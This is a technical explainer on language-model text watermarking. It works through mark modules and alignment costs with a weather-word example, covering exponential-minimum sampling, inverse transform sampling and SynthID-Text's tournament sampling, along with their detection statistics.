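# Mark modules in language-model watermarking: tournament sampling, exponential-minimum sampling and selection over a hidden variable

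## What is a mark module, and what does its alignment cost measure?

A text watermark for a language model is a statistical pattern in the model's choices among acceptable words. It adds no hidden characters or extra words. Readers cannot see the pattern, but anyone with the secret key can test a text for it. The model's small choices add up to evidence over a few hundred words.

A company can also detect its model's text without a watermark, either by storing everything the model writes and searching the store or by training a classifier to recognise machine prose. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), who introduced Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, object that a store raises privacy problems and that classifiers perform inconsistently, with more false alarms for some groups, such as non-native speakers. A watermark needs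 neither a store nor a classifier, but it works only if the model's operator chooses to apply it. Google has built SynthID-Text into its Gemini chatbots, and Anthropic uses a version of it in Claude, according to its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026).

Such a watermark has to supply secret randomness and turn it into a choice of words that someone can check afterwards. The mark module handles the second task by changing a small step in ordinary text generation.

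### From a random draw to a keyed one

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. For example, after "The weather today is cold and", a model might give grey a probability of 0.50, overcast 0.30, gloomy 0.15 and cloudy 0.05 (figures from Sebastian Raschka's slides *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, August 2026). A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, nearly all of which would have probabilities close to zero here.

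The computer then draws a word at random. One way to picture the draw is to lay the words along a line from 0 to 1, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. Grey runs from 0 to 0.50, overcast from 0.50 to 0.80, gloomy from 0.80 to 0.95 and cloudy from 0.95 to 1. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and chooses the word whose stretch contains it, so 0.62 gives overcast. It then adds the word to the text and repeats the process.

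Operators usually adjust the probabilities before the draw. The most common control is temperature, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If the figures above hold at temperature 1, they become roughly 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01 at temperature 0.5, and 0.38, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.12 at temperature 2. Lowering the temperature therefore concentrates the draw on the most likely token. Operators may also keep only the k most likely tokens (top-k) or the smallest set that covers a share p of the probability (top-p). Dathathri and colleagues use "next-token distribution" to mean the distribution that remains after all these adjustments, which is the one that matters for watermarking.

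Entropy measures how much uncertainty that distribution contains. Four equally likely words would have an entropy of 2 bits. The weather example has about 1.65 bits, or about 1.17 at temperature 0.5. Some steps have almost no entropy. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia* where the next word has to be "Mathematica", so a watermark that works through the choice of words can't add any signal at that step.

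Computers usually generate "random" numbers from a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. A watermark replaces the usual seed with one computed from a secret key and the preceding tokens. In the experiments of Dathathri and colleagues, the seed is a hash of the key and the last four tokens. A hash function turns any input into a number of fixed length, and a small change to the input gives an unrelated output. Without the key, nobody can feasibly tell the outputs from true random numbers. In the example, if each word is one token, the input is "today is cold and" plus the key. If this yields 0.62, the model writes "overcast", and it would do so again whenever the key, these four words and the probabilities were the same. Different preceding words would have given a different number and perhaps a different choice.

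Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players read their moves from the digits of pi. The moves look as random as dice rolls, but someone who knows pi and has a record of the game can work out where they came from.

Someone who checks a text has the text and the key, so they can recompute the keyed number at every position. But they usually lack the prompt, and may lack the model, so they don't know the probabilities and can't simply rerun the draw. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) illustrates a way around this with a vocabulary of only two tokens, 0 and 1. The model writes 0 if the keyed number ξ is at most the probability of 0, and writes 1 otherwise. Whatever that probability was, a number near 0 tends to go with the token 0 and a number near 1 with the token 1. The checker can therefore compute the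 distance |y − ξ| for each token y and add up the distances.

If both tokens have probability 0.5 at every step, the average alignment cost is 0.25 for a watermarked token and 0.5 for a token unrelated to the key. Over 100 tokens, the totals are about 25 and 50, and the total for unrelated text rarely differs from 50 by more than about 6, so the two kinds of text are easy to tell apart. But if the model gives one token a probability of 0.99 at every step, the average cost of a watermarked token rises to 0.49, and 100 tokens are no longer enough to distinguish watermarked text from unrelated text.

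The most common way to obtain the seed is to hash the recent context. The checker then needs only the text and the key, but changing one word also changes the seeds for the next few positions. Kuditipudi and colleagues instead use a long secret sequence of random numbers, and other schemes derive the seed from the meaning of the preceding text.

### Mark and MarkCost

*WaterPool* (Huang and Wan, 2025) divides a watermark into two parts that share only the key. The key module supplies a key at each step of generation and tries to restore the same key at detection. The mark module has two functions: F takes the key and the next-token distribution and returns a modified distribution, and S takes a token and the restored key and returns a number. In the keyed draw above, F takes the key 0.62 and returns a distribution in which "overcast" has probability 1 and every other token has probability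 0.

Only the key passes between the two modules, so an engineer can in principle join any key module to any mark module, though the pairing may not perform well. *MARKMYWORDS* (Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) had already arranged existing watermarks into interchangeable blocks, tested the combinations and found limits. For instance, a detector that adds up token scores position by position works poorly with a fixed secret sequence, because deleting one word at the start of the text misaligns every later word with its random number.

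Kodama, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *SIMKEY*, reduce the mark module to its bare requirements. They had built a new key module and wanted it to work with other people's mark modules, so they asked what it would have to assume about them. Their answer is two functions:

- **Mark** takes a key and the preceding tokens and returns the next token or tokens. It calls the language model along the way.
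- **MarkCost** takes a key and a token and returns a real number, the alignment cost. The lower the cost, the more likely it is that Mark produced the token with that key.

The alignment cost depends on both the token and the key. It does not measure the quality of the prose, whether it sounds machine-written, or how probable the token was. The definition refers to a candidate key because, with the wrong key, a watermarked token's cost is no lower than expected by chance. Kuditipudi and colleagues had earlier used the term for the fit between a block of text and a stretch of their secret sequence. Kodama and colleagues apply it to single tokens, and the detector adds up the costs.

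MarkCost does not use the next-token distribution, so detection takes little compute because it doesn't require running the language model again. Some watermarks do require the model for detection. The preprint of *WaterPool* (Huang and Wan, 2024) lists a mark module whose score compares a token's modified probability with its original probability, and a detector can't compute either one without the model.

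For SynthID-Text, Dathathri and colleagues divide a watermark into a random seed generator, a sampling algorithm and a scoring function. The seed generator corresponds to a key module, and the sampling algorithm and scoring function together correspond to a mark module. The match is inexact in one respect, because their scoring function returns a number for a whole text, whereas MarkCost applies to a single token.

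| Task | Huang and Wan | Kodama and colleagues | Dathathri and colleagues | Piet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the seed | Key module | Key module | Random seed generator | Randomness source |
| Choose the token | Mark module, function F | Mark | Sampling algorithm | Sampling algorithm |
| Score the token | Mark module, function S | MarkCost | Part of the scoring function | Per-token statistic |
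| Score the text | Sum of the statistics | Sum of the costs | Scoring function | Score function |

The papers also differ in direction. Dathathri and colleagues and Huang and Wan use scores that are high for watermarked text, while Kodama and colleagues use costs that are low for it. The pseudocode in Kodama and colleagues mistakenly uses the probability of a value "as large as" the observed cost, but their text and formulas correctly use the probability of one at least as low. From here on, a lower alignment cost always means stronger evidence of the watermark. Negating a score turns it into a cost without changing the strength of the evidence.

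### Three families, and the green list they depart from

Kodama and colleagues tested their key module with three mark modules, which represent the main families that don't use a list of favoured words.

Exponential-minimum sampling gives every token in the vocabulary its own keyed random number between 0 and 1. It then divides the negative logarithm of each number by the token's probability and picks the token with the smallest result. Watermarked text therefore contains more tokens with keyed numbers close to 1 than chance would produce.

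Tournament sampling, the method used in SynthID-Text, draws a group of candidate tokens from the next-token distribution and eliminates them in rounds, using keyed scores that are usually 0 or 1. The winner tends to have more 1s than a token chosen without the key.

Selection over a hidden variable lets the model write several drafts as usual, then keeps the one with the highest keyed score. *WaterMax* (Giboulot and Furon, 2024) applies this method one passage at a time, and the key does not influence how the model writes any single draft.

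In Giboulot and Furon's scheme, the hidden variable is a number that a keyed random generator assigns to each token of a finished draft. The numbers add up to a score for the draft. The variable is hidden in the sense that a reader without the key cannot compute it. The term does not refer to anything inside the model, such as its weights or internal activity. The scheme does not change the model, its temperature or its sampling method.

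All three families differ from the best-known early method, the green list of Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, described in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). In that method, the seed randomly splits the vocabulary into a green part, often half of it, and a red part. The program adds a constant δ to the raw score of every green token before converting the scores into probabilities. This is equivalent to multiplying the green probabilities by e to the power δ and rescaling, as *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) explains. Suppose the key makes "overcast" and "cloudy" green, and δ is 2. "Overcast" rises from 0.30 to about 0.68 and "cloudy" from 0.05 to 0.11, while "grey" falls from 0.50 to 0.15. The detector counts green tokens. A larger δ makes the count climb faster, which gives the detector more evidence, but it also moves the text further from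 what the model would have written. The three families keep the model's probabilities and instead change how a token is drawn or how one of several finished drafts is chosen.

### Evidence, room for choice and distortion

A watermark detector tests the null hypothesis that the text is independent of the key. This is true of human writing and of output from any model that does not use that key, including models watermarked with a different key. Failing to reject the null hypothesis therefore does not show that a person wrote the text.

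The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of an alignment cost at least as low as the observed one. In the simplest case, half the vocabulary is on a green list at each step. An unrelated text of 16 tokens then has a 1 in 65,536 chance of consisting entirely of green tokens, so a text that does has a p-value of about 0.000015. The probability that the text is unmarked is a different quantity, because it also depends on how common watermarked texts are among the texts people submit for checking.

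To compare methods, researchers fix the false positive rate, the share of unwatermarked texts wrongly flagged, and measure the true positive rate, the share of watermarked texts caught. Dathathri and colleagues and Kodama and colleagues both report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, written TPR at 1% FPR. This measure suits experiments better than practice, where watermarked texts may be rare. If 1 text in 100 carries the watermark and the detector catches 90% of those, then among 10,000 texts it raises 90 correct alarms and 99 false ones. Giboulot and Furon hold their detectors to a false positive rate of one in a million, so their catch rates can't be compared directly with those measured at 1%.

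How much evidence a single token can yield depends on how much choice the model had. A convenient measure is the collision probability C, the chance that two independent draws from the next-token distribution give the same token. It equals the sum of the squared probabilities. For the weather example,

C = 0.50² + 0.30² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.365.

C is near 1 when one token has nearly all the probability, as with "Mathematica", and near 0 when many tokens share it. The two-token scheme shows why C is used rather than some other measure of spread. The average alignment cost there is exactly C/2 for a watermarked token and 1/2 for an unrelated one, so the gap that the detector relies on is (1 − C)/2. Kuditipudi and colleagues state their guarantees in terms of watermark potential, which is 1 minus the average probability of the tokens that appear in a text. At a single step its expected value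 is 1 − C, or 0.635 in the example. They also prove that where the model has no choice of token, no test can detect a watermark that preserves the model's distribution.

A mark module is distortion-free if its output, averaged over random keys, has the model's original distribution. This property separates the three families from the green list. Kuditipudi and colleagues' formal definition requires that, for every distribution and every token, the probability over random keys that the module picks the token equals the probability the model gave it. The keyed draw along the line meets this condition because a uniformly random number lands in overcast's stretch with probability 0.30, the same probability the model gave it. The green list fails because averaging over random lists flattens the distribution. With δ at 2, averaging over all six ways to make two of the four weather words green lowers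 grey from 0.50 to 0.44 and raises cloudy from 0.05 to 0.065.

Papers appear to contradict each other about which watermarks are distortion-free. Giboulot and Furon count the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's original version of exponential-minimum sampling, which computes its seed by hashing the last few tokens, as distortion-free, but Kuditipudi and colleagues do not. They disagree largely about whether the definition covers only the sampling rule or also the way seeds are generated. The sampling rule meets the definition whenever the seed is fresh, but the seed repeats whenever the same few tokens recur, and the same random numbers then push the text in the same direction again. Kuditipudi and colleagues observed this in answers to prompts such as a request for a list of 20 movies. Huang and Wan assign the two conditions to different modules: the mark module has to be unbiased for a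 random key, and the key module has to supply independent keys. Dathathri and colleagues instead define increasingly strong versions of the property, which cover a single token, a whole text and a series of texts.

Even a proof that covers whole texts does not guarantee that texts generated with the same key are independent. *CertMark* (2026), which describes a watermark that also carries a short message, proves that the text has exactly the model's distribution when the key is random, but notes that its experiments, like those of earlier work, reuse one key. Each text still has the model's distribution over the random choice of that key, but repeating a prompt with the same message produces the same text.

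## How does exponential-minimum sampling choose a token?

Exponential-minimum sampling begins once the model has computed its next-token distribution. Using the seed from the key module, the program gives every token in the vocabulary its own random number u between 0 and 1. For each token it then computes

−log u / p,

where p is the token's probability and log is the natural logarithm, and it writes the token with the smallest result.

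The quantity −log u is close to 0 when u is close to 1 and grows without limit as u approaches 0. A high keyed number therefore favours a token, and dividing by p disadvantages tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Suppose the keyed numbers after "The weather today is cold and" are 0.40 for grey, 0.80 for overcast, 0.90 for gloomy and 0.30 for cloudy.

| Token | p | u | −log u | −log u / p |
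|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.916 | 1.83 |
| overcast | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.74 |
| gloomy | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.70 |
| cloudy | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.204 | 24.1 |

Gloomy wins narrowly, although the model gave overcast twice the probability. With a keyed number of 0.89 instead of 0.90, gloomy would have scored 0.78 and lost to overcast. A token with probability zero, such as one that top-k has removed, has an infinite score, so it can never win.

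### Why each token keeps its own probability

Exponential-minimum sampling preserves the model's distribution, whereas the simpler rule of picking the token with the largest product of p and u distorts it. Given two tokens with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, exponential-minimum sampling chooses the first exactly 70% of the time, while the simpler rule chooses it about 79% of the time. Kuditipudi et al. and Kodama et al. both prove in a few lines that exponential-minimum sampling preserves the distribution.

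If u is uniform between 0 and 1, then −log u exceeds a value t exactly when u is below e^(−t), which happens with probability e^(−t). This is the exponential distribution with rate 1, the usual model for the wait until a random event that happens once per unit of time on average. Dividing by the token's probability p stretches the wait, so −log u / p exceeds t with probability e^(−pt). In effect, each token has an alarm clock that rings at a random moment, with rate p, and the program writes the token whose clock rings first.

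For token i to win at time x, its own clock must ring at x, which has probability density pᵢe^(−pᵢx), and every other clock must still be silent, which has probability e^(−pⱼx) for each other token j. Multiplying these terms together adds up the exponents, and since the probabilities sum to 1, the product is pᵢe^(−x). Integrating over all x from 0 to infinity gives

P(token i wins) = pᵢ.

Starting the integral at t instead of 0 gives pᵢe^(−t), the probability that token i wins and its clock rings later than t. This is a product of one factor for the token and one for the time, so the winning token and the time of the first ring are independent. The wait for the first ring is therefore exponential with mean 1 however likely the winner was, and the alignment cost depends on this.

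The proof assumes fresh, independent numbers at every step, which a key module that repeats its seeds does not supply.

### Powers and Gumbel noise

The same rule appears in the literature in two other forms. Scott Aaronson, who proposed it as a watermark, told AXRP (2023), a podcast about research on AI risk, that the program should choose the token with the largest value of u^(1/p). The logarithm of that power is log u / p, which is the score above with its sign reversed, so the token with the largest power has the smallest score. In the example, the powers are 0.160 for grey, 0.475 for overcast, 0.495 for gloomy and about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ for cloudy. Cloudy's exponent is 20, so it has almost no chance of being chosen unless its keyed number is very close to 1.

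In the other form, the program adds noise to the logarithm of each probability and takes the largest sum. The noise is −log(−log u), which follows the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail that statisticians use to describe maxima. The sum is

log p − log(−log u) = −log(−log u / p),

so the largest sum again belongs to the token with the smallest score. The four sums are −0.61, 0.30, 0.35 and −3.18, and gloomy wins once more. Statisticians knew this way of sampling as the Gumbel-max trick long before anyone watermarked a language model. It suits language models because their raw scores are log-probabilities plus a constant, and adding the same constant to every token does not change the winner. "Gumbel-max watermark", "ExpMin" and "EXP" are therefore names for one sampling rule.

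Aaronson said he found the rule by writing down the properties he wanted and working backwards. Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* that these properties almost determine the rule. They considered every rule that computes a score from a token's p and u and picks the token with the highest score. They required the rule to give the right odds between any two tokens and to be unaffected by merging two tokens into one. If "overcast" and "gloomy" became a single token with probability 0.45, the higher of their two scores would need the same distribution as that token's score. Alarm clocks have this property, because the first ring from two clocks with rates 0.30 and 0.15 arrives at rate 0.45. Any distortion-free rule that meets these requirements must rank the tokens by log u / p.

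### The cost of the chosen token

The detector cannot compute −log u / p because it doesn't have access to p, so it uses −log u for the token that appears in the text. In the example, this alignment cost is 0.105 for "gloomy". The detector needs only that token's keyed number, while the generator needs one for every token it might choose, which can mean 32,000 numbers per step for a LLaMA model.

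A writer who does not have the key chooses tokens without regard to their keyed numbers, so each chosen token's number is uniform and its cost is exponential with mean 1. This holds for any text and any writer, so an operator can set the false positive rate without knowing anything about the model, the prompt or the topic.

With the watermark, the first clock rings after an exponential wait with mean 1, and the cost is that wait multiplied by the winner's probability. Given that token i won, the cost is therefore exponential with mean pᵢ. It averages 0.50 when the model writes "grey" and 0.05 when it writes "cloudy". Each token appears with its own probability, so the overall mean is

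0.50 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.365,

which is the collision probability C. The expected gap between unrelated and watermarked text is 1 − C per token, here 0.635. Over 100 steps like this one, the total cost would average 100 for unrelated text, with a standard deviation of 10, and 36.5 for watermarked text, with a standard deviation of about 4. The Gamma distribution converts such a total into a p-value, as a later section explains.

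The same effect appears in the keyed numbers. Li and colleagues give the probability that the chosen token's number is at most r as the sum of pᵢr^(1/pᵢ) over all tokens. In the weather example, the number exceeds 0.9 about 30% of the time, compared with 10% in unrelated text.

The gap shrinks toward zero as the model becomes more certain. In Aaronson's example, GPT gave "hill" a probability above 99% after "The ball rolls down the", so the gap was below 0.02. Kuditipudi and colleagues measured the average watermark potential, which equals this gap, on 200 prompts per model. It was 0.67 for OPT-1.3B and 0.59 for LLaMA-7B, two open models continuing news articles, but 0.28 for Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions.

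The length of text needed rises with the inverse square of the gap, because the difference between the two totals grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while random scatter grows only with the square root of that number. Kuditipudi and colleagues' bound on the p-value has this form, and by that bound the drop from 0.59 to 0.28 requires more than four times as many tokens. Aaronson told AXRP that he had proved a similar result in terms of entropy, in which the number of tokens grows as log(1/α) divided by the square of the average entropy per token, where α is the acceptable chance of error. The length needed therefore increases slowly as α is reduced, but quickly as entropy falls.

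### Scoring with log(1 − u) instead

Aaronson's detection score is log(1/(1 − u)), not −log u. Reversing its sign gives log(1 − u), for which lower values are stronger evidence of a watermark. Kuditipudi and colleagues prove their theorems with −log u, whose expected gap is exactly 1 minus the token's probability, but run their experiments with log(1 − u), which they found performs better. Kodama and colleagues use −log u.

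On unrelated text, −log u and log(1 − u) have the same spread, because 1 − u is uniform whenever u is, but they are sensitive to different keyed numbers. As u rises from 0.9 to 0.999, −log u falls by only 0.10, whereas log(1 − u) falls from −2.3 to −6.9. A low number such as 0.01 adds 4.6 to a total of −log u and almost nothing to a total of log(1 − u). The first total therefore depends mostly on how often low numbers occur, and the second on how often numbers very close to 1 occur.

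The table compares the average costs for the weather example and for a nearly certain step, where one token has probability 0.95 and another has 0.05.

| | −log u | log(1 − u) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of "gloomy" at u = 0.90 | 0.105 | −2.30 |
| Average, unrelated text | 1 | −1 |
| Average, watermarked, weather example | 0.365 | −1.89 |
| Average, watermarked, nearly certain step | 0.905 | −1.16 |

In the weather example, log(1 − u) has the wider gap, 0.89 against 0.635, but its totals for watermarked text also scatter about three times as much, so −log u separates the two kinds of text slightly better. At the nearly certain step, log(1 − u) separates them better. Most of the evidence there comes from the rare occasions when the unlikely token wins, which usually requires a keyed number above 0.95. The value of −log u is nearly the same at 0.95 as at 0.999, so it loses much of that evidence.

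Li and colleagues proved a theorem comparing how quickly the two scores reduce the share of missed texts in the worst case, given a cap on the probability of the model's most likely token. The score log(1 − u) is better when the cap is between about 0.82 and 0.999, and −log u is better when it is lower. They then recorded 4,997 steps of ChatGPT-3.5-turbo on twenty prompts, and the most likely token had a probability above 0.82 at 57% of those steps. This helps explain why log(1 − u) usually works better in practice, though the share will vary with the model, the task and the temperature. The score log(1 − u) also missed fewer watermarked texts in their tests on the open models OPT-1.3B and Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B, with the false positive rate set at 5%.

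Neither cost is the best possible. If the favourite token's probability is at most 1 − Δ, with Δ no greater than one half, Li and colleagues' optimal score is

log(u^(Δ/(1−Δ)) + u^((1−Δ)/Δ)),

with high values for watermarked text. It compares how likely u is with and without the watermark in the hardest case that the ceiling allows, where one token has probability 1 − Δ and a second token has all the rest. This score missed the fewest texts in their experiments. Its weakness is that someone has to choose Δ before seeing the text, and if Δ is zero, so that complete certainty is possible, no score can guarantee any power at all. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025), which uses such sums as baselines, sets Δ at 0.2. Li and colleagues also assume independent keyed numbers at every step. *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision*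 (2025) extends the search for optimal scores to texts in which the numbers repeat.

### From Aaronson's proposal to a published method

Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, began working on AI safety at OpenAI in 2022, where his main project was a watermark for GPT. *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, which he gave that November, explains only the simplest case, in which the model considers several tokens equally likely. The program then picks the token with the highest value of a secret keyed function. Exponential-minimum sampling makes the same choice in that case, because dividing every −log u by the same p does not change their order. Aaronson called the general case "a little more technical" and left it out. The OpenAI engineer Jan Hendrik Kirchner had already built a working prototype, and a few hundred tokens seemed enough for a reasonable signal.

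The full rule became public in April 2023 with the AXRP interview. Aaronson said his main insight, that a watermark need not reduce output quality at all, came the previous autumn. Until then, it had seemed natural to expect a trade-off like the green list's.

In Aaronson's version, each candidate's keyed number comes from a pseudorandom function of five tokens, the candidate and the four before it. He described five as a compromise. If an editor is likely to change one word in every K, the window should be shorter than K so that some windows survive intact. Within that limit, it should be as long as possible, because longer word combinations recur less often and the pattern is harder to notice. The rule is deterministic once the key and context are set, so he also suggested mixing in some ordinary random draws for operators who want varied answers. Piet and colleagues later tested this idea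 by skipping the watermark on a random share of tokens.

Aaronson also considered publishing the key, which would let anyone check a text without relying on OpenAI. But a cheater could then keep editing a text until the detector no longer flagged it, and a rival could put the watermark into offensive text and blame it on GPT. He concluded that the key has to stay secret to prevent the second abuse.

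Aaronson did not describe the scheme in a paper at the time. His blog post *Palate cleanser* (2023) links to a video and slides of a talk on watermarking that he gave at a workshop in Berkeley. Kuditipudi and colleagues cite the podcast and call the scheme "ongoing unpublished work". Piet and colleagues credit it jointly to Aaronson and Kirchner. According to Li and colleagues, OpenAI implemented it internally.

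In their July 2023 paper, Kuditipudi and colleagues wrote up the method in full, with proofs and experiments. They kept Aaronson's sampling rule and detection score but replaced the hash of recent tokens with their long secret sequence, in which each entry holds one number for every token in the vocabulary. The detector therefore has to find which stretch of the sequence matches the text. A later section covers this problem along with editing.

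### Inverse transform sampling

The same paper introduces a second distortion-free sampling rule, inverse transform sampling, which needs only one random number per step. It uses the first section's keyed draw along a line, but with the vocabulary in a secret shuffled order. Any order keeps the method distortion-free. Suppose the vocabulary held only the four weather words and the shuffle produced the order cloudy, grey, gloomy, overcast. Cloudy would cover the line from 0 to 0.05, grey from there to 0.55, gloomy to 0.70 and overcast to 1. A keyed number of 0.62 would therefore select gloomy.

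The detector has the shuffled order but not the lengths of the stretches. It converts the token's place in the order into a position between 0 and 1, with the first token at 0 and the last at 1, and compares this position with the keyed number. Gloomy is third of four, so its position is 0.67 and its distance from the keyed number is |0.62 − 0.67|, or about 0.05. With a large vocabulary, the average distance for an unrelated token is one third. The shuffle spreads likely and unlikely words evenly along the line, whatever text the detector receives. In principle each step has its own shuffle, but Kuditipudi and colleagues use one throughout to save computation, and they saw no loss of power.

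The proofs use a different cost, as they do for the exponential method. This cost is the negative of the product (keyed number − 1/2) × (token's position − 1/2). For a large vocabulary, the expected gap in this cost is (1 − C)/12, or about 0.053 in the weather example, compared with 0.635 for −log u. The gap is 12 times smaller, but so is the random scatter of the cost on unrelated text, so the two gaps are equal relative to the scatter.

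Inverse transform sampling is nevertheless weaker in practice. Kuditipudi and colleagues generated 500 continuations of news articles with each of OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B and compared median p-values at different lengths. The exponential method needed roughly a third to a half as many tokens to reach a similarly low p-value. They do not isolate the cause, but the shapes of the distributions explain at least part of it. For unrelated text, the product cost scatters evenly around its average, while a sum of exponential costs falls far below its average much less often than it rises far above it. An unusually low total is therefore stronger evidence under −log u. If every step were like the weather example, a standard estimate of these tail probabilities suggests that inverse transform sampling would need nearly twice as many tokens. The experiments used the other pair of costs, |u − position|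 and log(1 − u). The first can't fall more than 1/3 below its average for unrelated text, however unlikely the chosen token was, while the second has no lower limit.

A better score can recover some of the lost strength. Li and colleagues studied steps in the limit where the vocabulary is very large, one token dominates and each of the others has a tiny probability. The distance between the keyed number and the token's position then cannot exceed the dominant token's probability in watermarked text, but it can in unrelated text. In their experiments, a score that uses this difference missed fewer watermarked texts than the plain distance did.

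The main advantage of inverse transform sampling is its small key. Each entry in the secret sequence is a single number, whereas the exponential method needs a number for every token in the vocabulary. With a sequence of 10,000 entries, Kuditipudi and colleagues' detector took 0.004 seconds on a laptop to compute the test statistic for inverse transform sampling and 2.2 seconds for the exponential method. They recommend inverse transform sampling for jobs such as filtering machine-written text out of a large training corpus, where speed matters more than catching short or heavily edited passages.

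## How does tournament sampling choose a token?

Tournament sampling gives each token a series of keyed bits, one per knockout round. In each round, a token with a 1 beats a token with a 0. Exponential-minimum sampling instead uses a single keyed number between 0 and 1 for each token.

Dathathri and colleagues call each round a layer and each bit a g-value. To compute a g-value, the program hashes the token together with the layer number and the seed from the key module. The hash is a whole number that is equally likely to fall in the lower or upper half of its range. The g-value is 0 if the hash is in the lower half and 1 if it is in the upper half, so it doesn't depend on the token's probability. Within a layer, copies of the same token have the same hash and therefore the same g-value.

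### Eight candidates and three layers

With m layers, the program draws 2^m candidates from the next-token distribution, so a likely token usually appears several times. It pairs the candidates at random and compares their g-values for layer one. The candidate with the higher value in each pair advances, and the program breaks ties at random. It then pairs the winners at random, compares their g-values for layer two, and continues until layer m leaves one token, which it outputs.

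Raschka illustrates this with three layers and the four weather words. The bits for layers one to three are 101 for grey, 010 for overcast, 001 for gloomy and 100 for cloudy. Eight draws produce four copies of grey, two of overcast and one each of gloomy and cloudy.

| Layer | Match | g-values | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cloudy, grey | 1, 1 | cloudy (coin toss) |
| 1 | overcast, grey | 0, 1 | grey |
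| 1 | gloomy, overcast | 0, 0 | overcast (coin toss) |
| 1 | grey, grey | 1, 1 | grey |
| 2 | cloudy, grey | 0, 0 | grey (coin toss) |
| 2 | overcast, grey | 1, 0 | overcast |
| 3 | grey, overcast | 1, 0 | grey |

Another set of draws or coin tosses could have produced a different winner from the same bits. This can't happen in exponential-minimum sampling, which is deterministic.

### A shortcut that draws no candidates

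SynthID-Text normally uses 30 layers. Actually running a tournament of that size would require 2^30 candidates, more than a billion, for every token. A short formula gives the winner's distribution without running the tournament.

Take a single match between two candidates, and let r be the total probability of all tokens whose g-value in this layer is 1. Suppose token x has a g-value of 1. If x is one of the two candidates, its opponent has a 0 with probability 1 − r, in which case x wins, and a 1 with probability r, in which case x wins half the time. Since x can occupy either of the two places, its chance of winning is

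2p(x) × [(1 − r) + r/2] = p(x) × (2 − r).

If x has a g-value of 0, it can win only by a coin toss against another token with a 0, so its chance is 2p(x) × (1 − r)/2, or p(x) × (1 − r). A single expression covers both cases:

new p(x) = p(x) × (1 + g(x) − r).

*Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule in this form. Once the g-values are fixed, the winners of separate matches are independent draws from the new distribution, so layer two applies the same rule to the output of layer one. After m layers, the program makes one ordinary random draw from the final distribution. If top-k has kept 100 tokens, as in the experiments of Dathathri and colleagues, 30 layers require 3,000 small multiplications instead of about a billion draws.

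In layer one of the weather example, grey and cloudy each have a 1, so r is 0.55. The program multiplies their probabilities by 1.45 and the probabilities of overcast and gloomy by 0.45. In layer two, only overcast has a 1, so r is 0.135. In layer three, r is about 0.686.

| Token | Bits | Model | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 101 | 0.50 | 0.725 | 0.627 | 0.824 |
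| overcast | 010 | 0.30 | 0.135 | 0.252 | 0.079 |
| gloomy | 001 | 0.15 | 0.068 | 0.058 | 0.077 |
| cloudy | 100 | 0.05 | 0.073 | 0.063 | 0.020 |

A layer can at most double a token's probability. The probability of overcast nearly doubles in layer two, where it is the only token with a 1, but grey is still much more likely. If top-k has removed a token, its probability starts at zero and stays there.

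### The signal in one layer

The detector recomputes the g-values of the token that appears in the text. If the text is unrelated to the key, each g-value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so their expected average is 0.5.

In watermarked text the average is higher, and the collision probability C determines by how much. The winner of a match has a 0 only if both candidates do. With probability C the two candidates are the same token, and that token has a 0 half the time. Otherwise they are different tokens with independent bits, and both have a 0 a quarter of the time. The chance that the winner has a 0 is therefore C/2 + (1 − C)/4, which makes its expected g-value

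1/2 + (1 − C)/4.

With C at 0.365, this is 0.659, averaged over seeds. The bits above give a higher value than most seeds would, because grey and cloudy together have a probability of 0.7975 after layer one. The average ranges from 0.5, when one token has all the probability, to 0.75, when the probability is spread over so many tokens that two draws almost never match. The gap between watermarked and unrelated text is proportional to 1 − C, as it was for exponential-minimum sampling with −log u.

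*More Haste, Less Speed* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also shows that the expected g-value is at most 3/4 − e^(−H)/4, where H is the entropy measured with natural logarithms. For the weather example, this bound is 0.670, slightly above the true value.

Later layers do not, on average, erase what layer one has left behind. Their bits are independent of the earlier ones and favour no token in advance, so the final winner has the same expected g-value for layer one as the winner of a layer-one match. The detector can therefore use all m bits of the token in the text. Dathathri and colleagues' simplest score is the mean of these bits over all tokens and layers. Reversing its sign gives the alignment cost of a single token:

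cost = −(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ)/m.

Grey has two 1s out of three, so its cost is −0.67. Each of the other words has a cost of −0.33. The average cost for unrelated tokens is −0.5.

Tournament sampling can also use biased bits or values other than bits. If each token had a 1 with probability q, the gap in one layer would be q(1 − q)(1 − C), and the standard deviation of an unrelated token's bit would be the square root of q(1 − q). The ratio of the gap to the standard deviation is greatest when q is one half. Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026), in *On Google’s SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System*, proved that this value of q also maximizes the detection rate, which supports the default in SynthID-Text.

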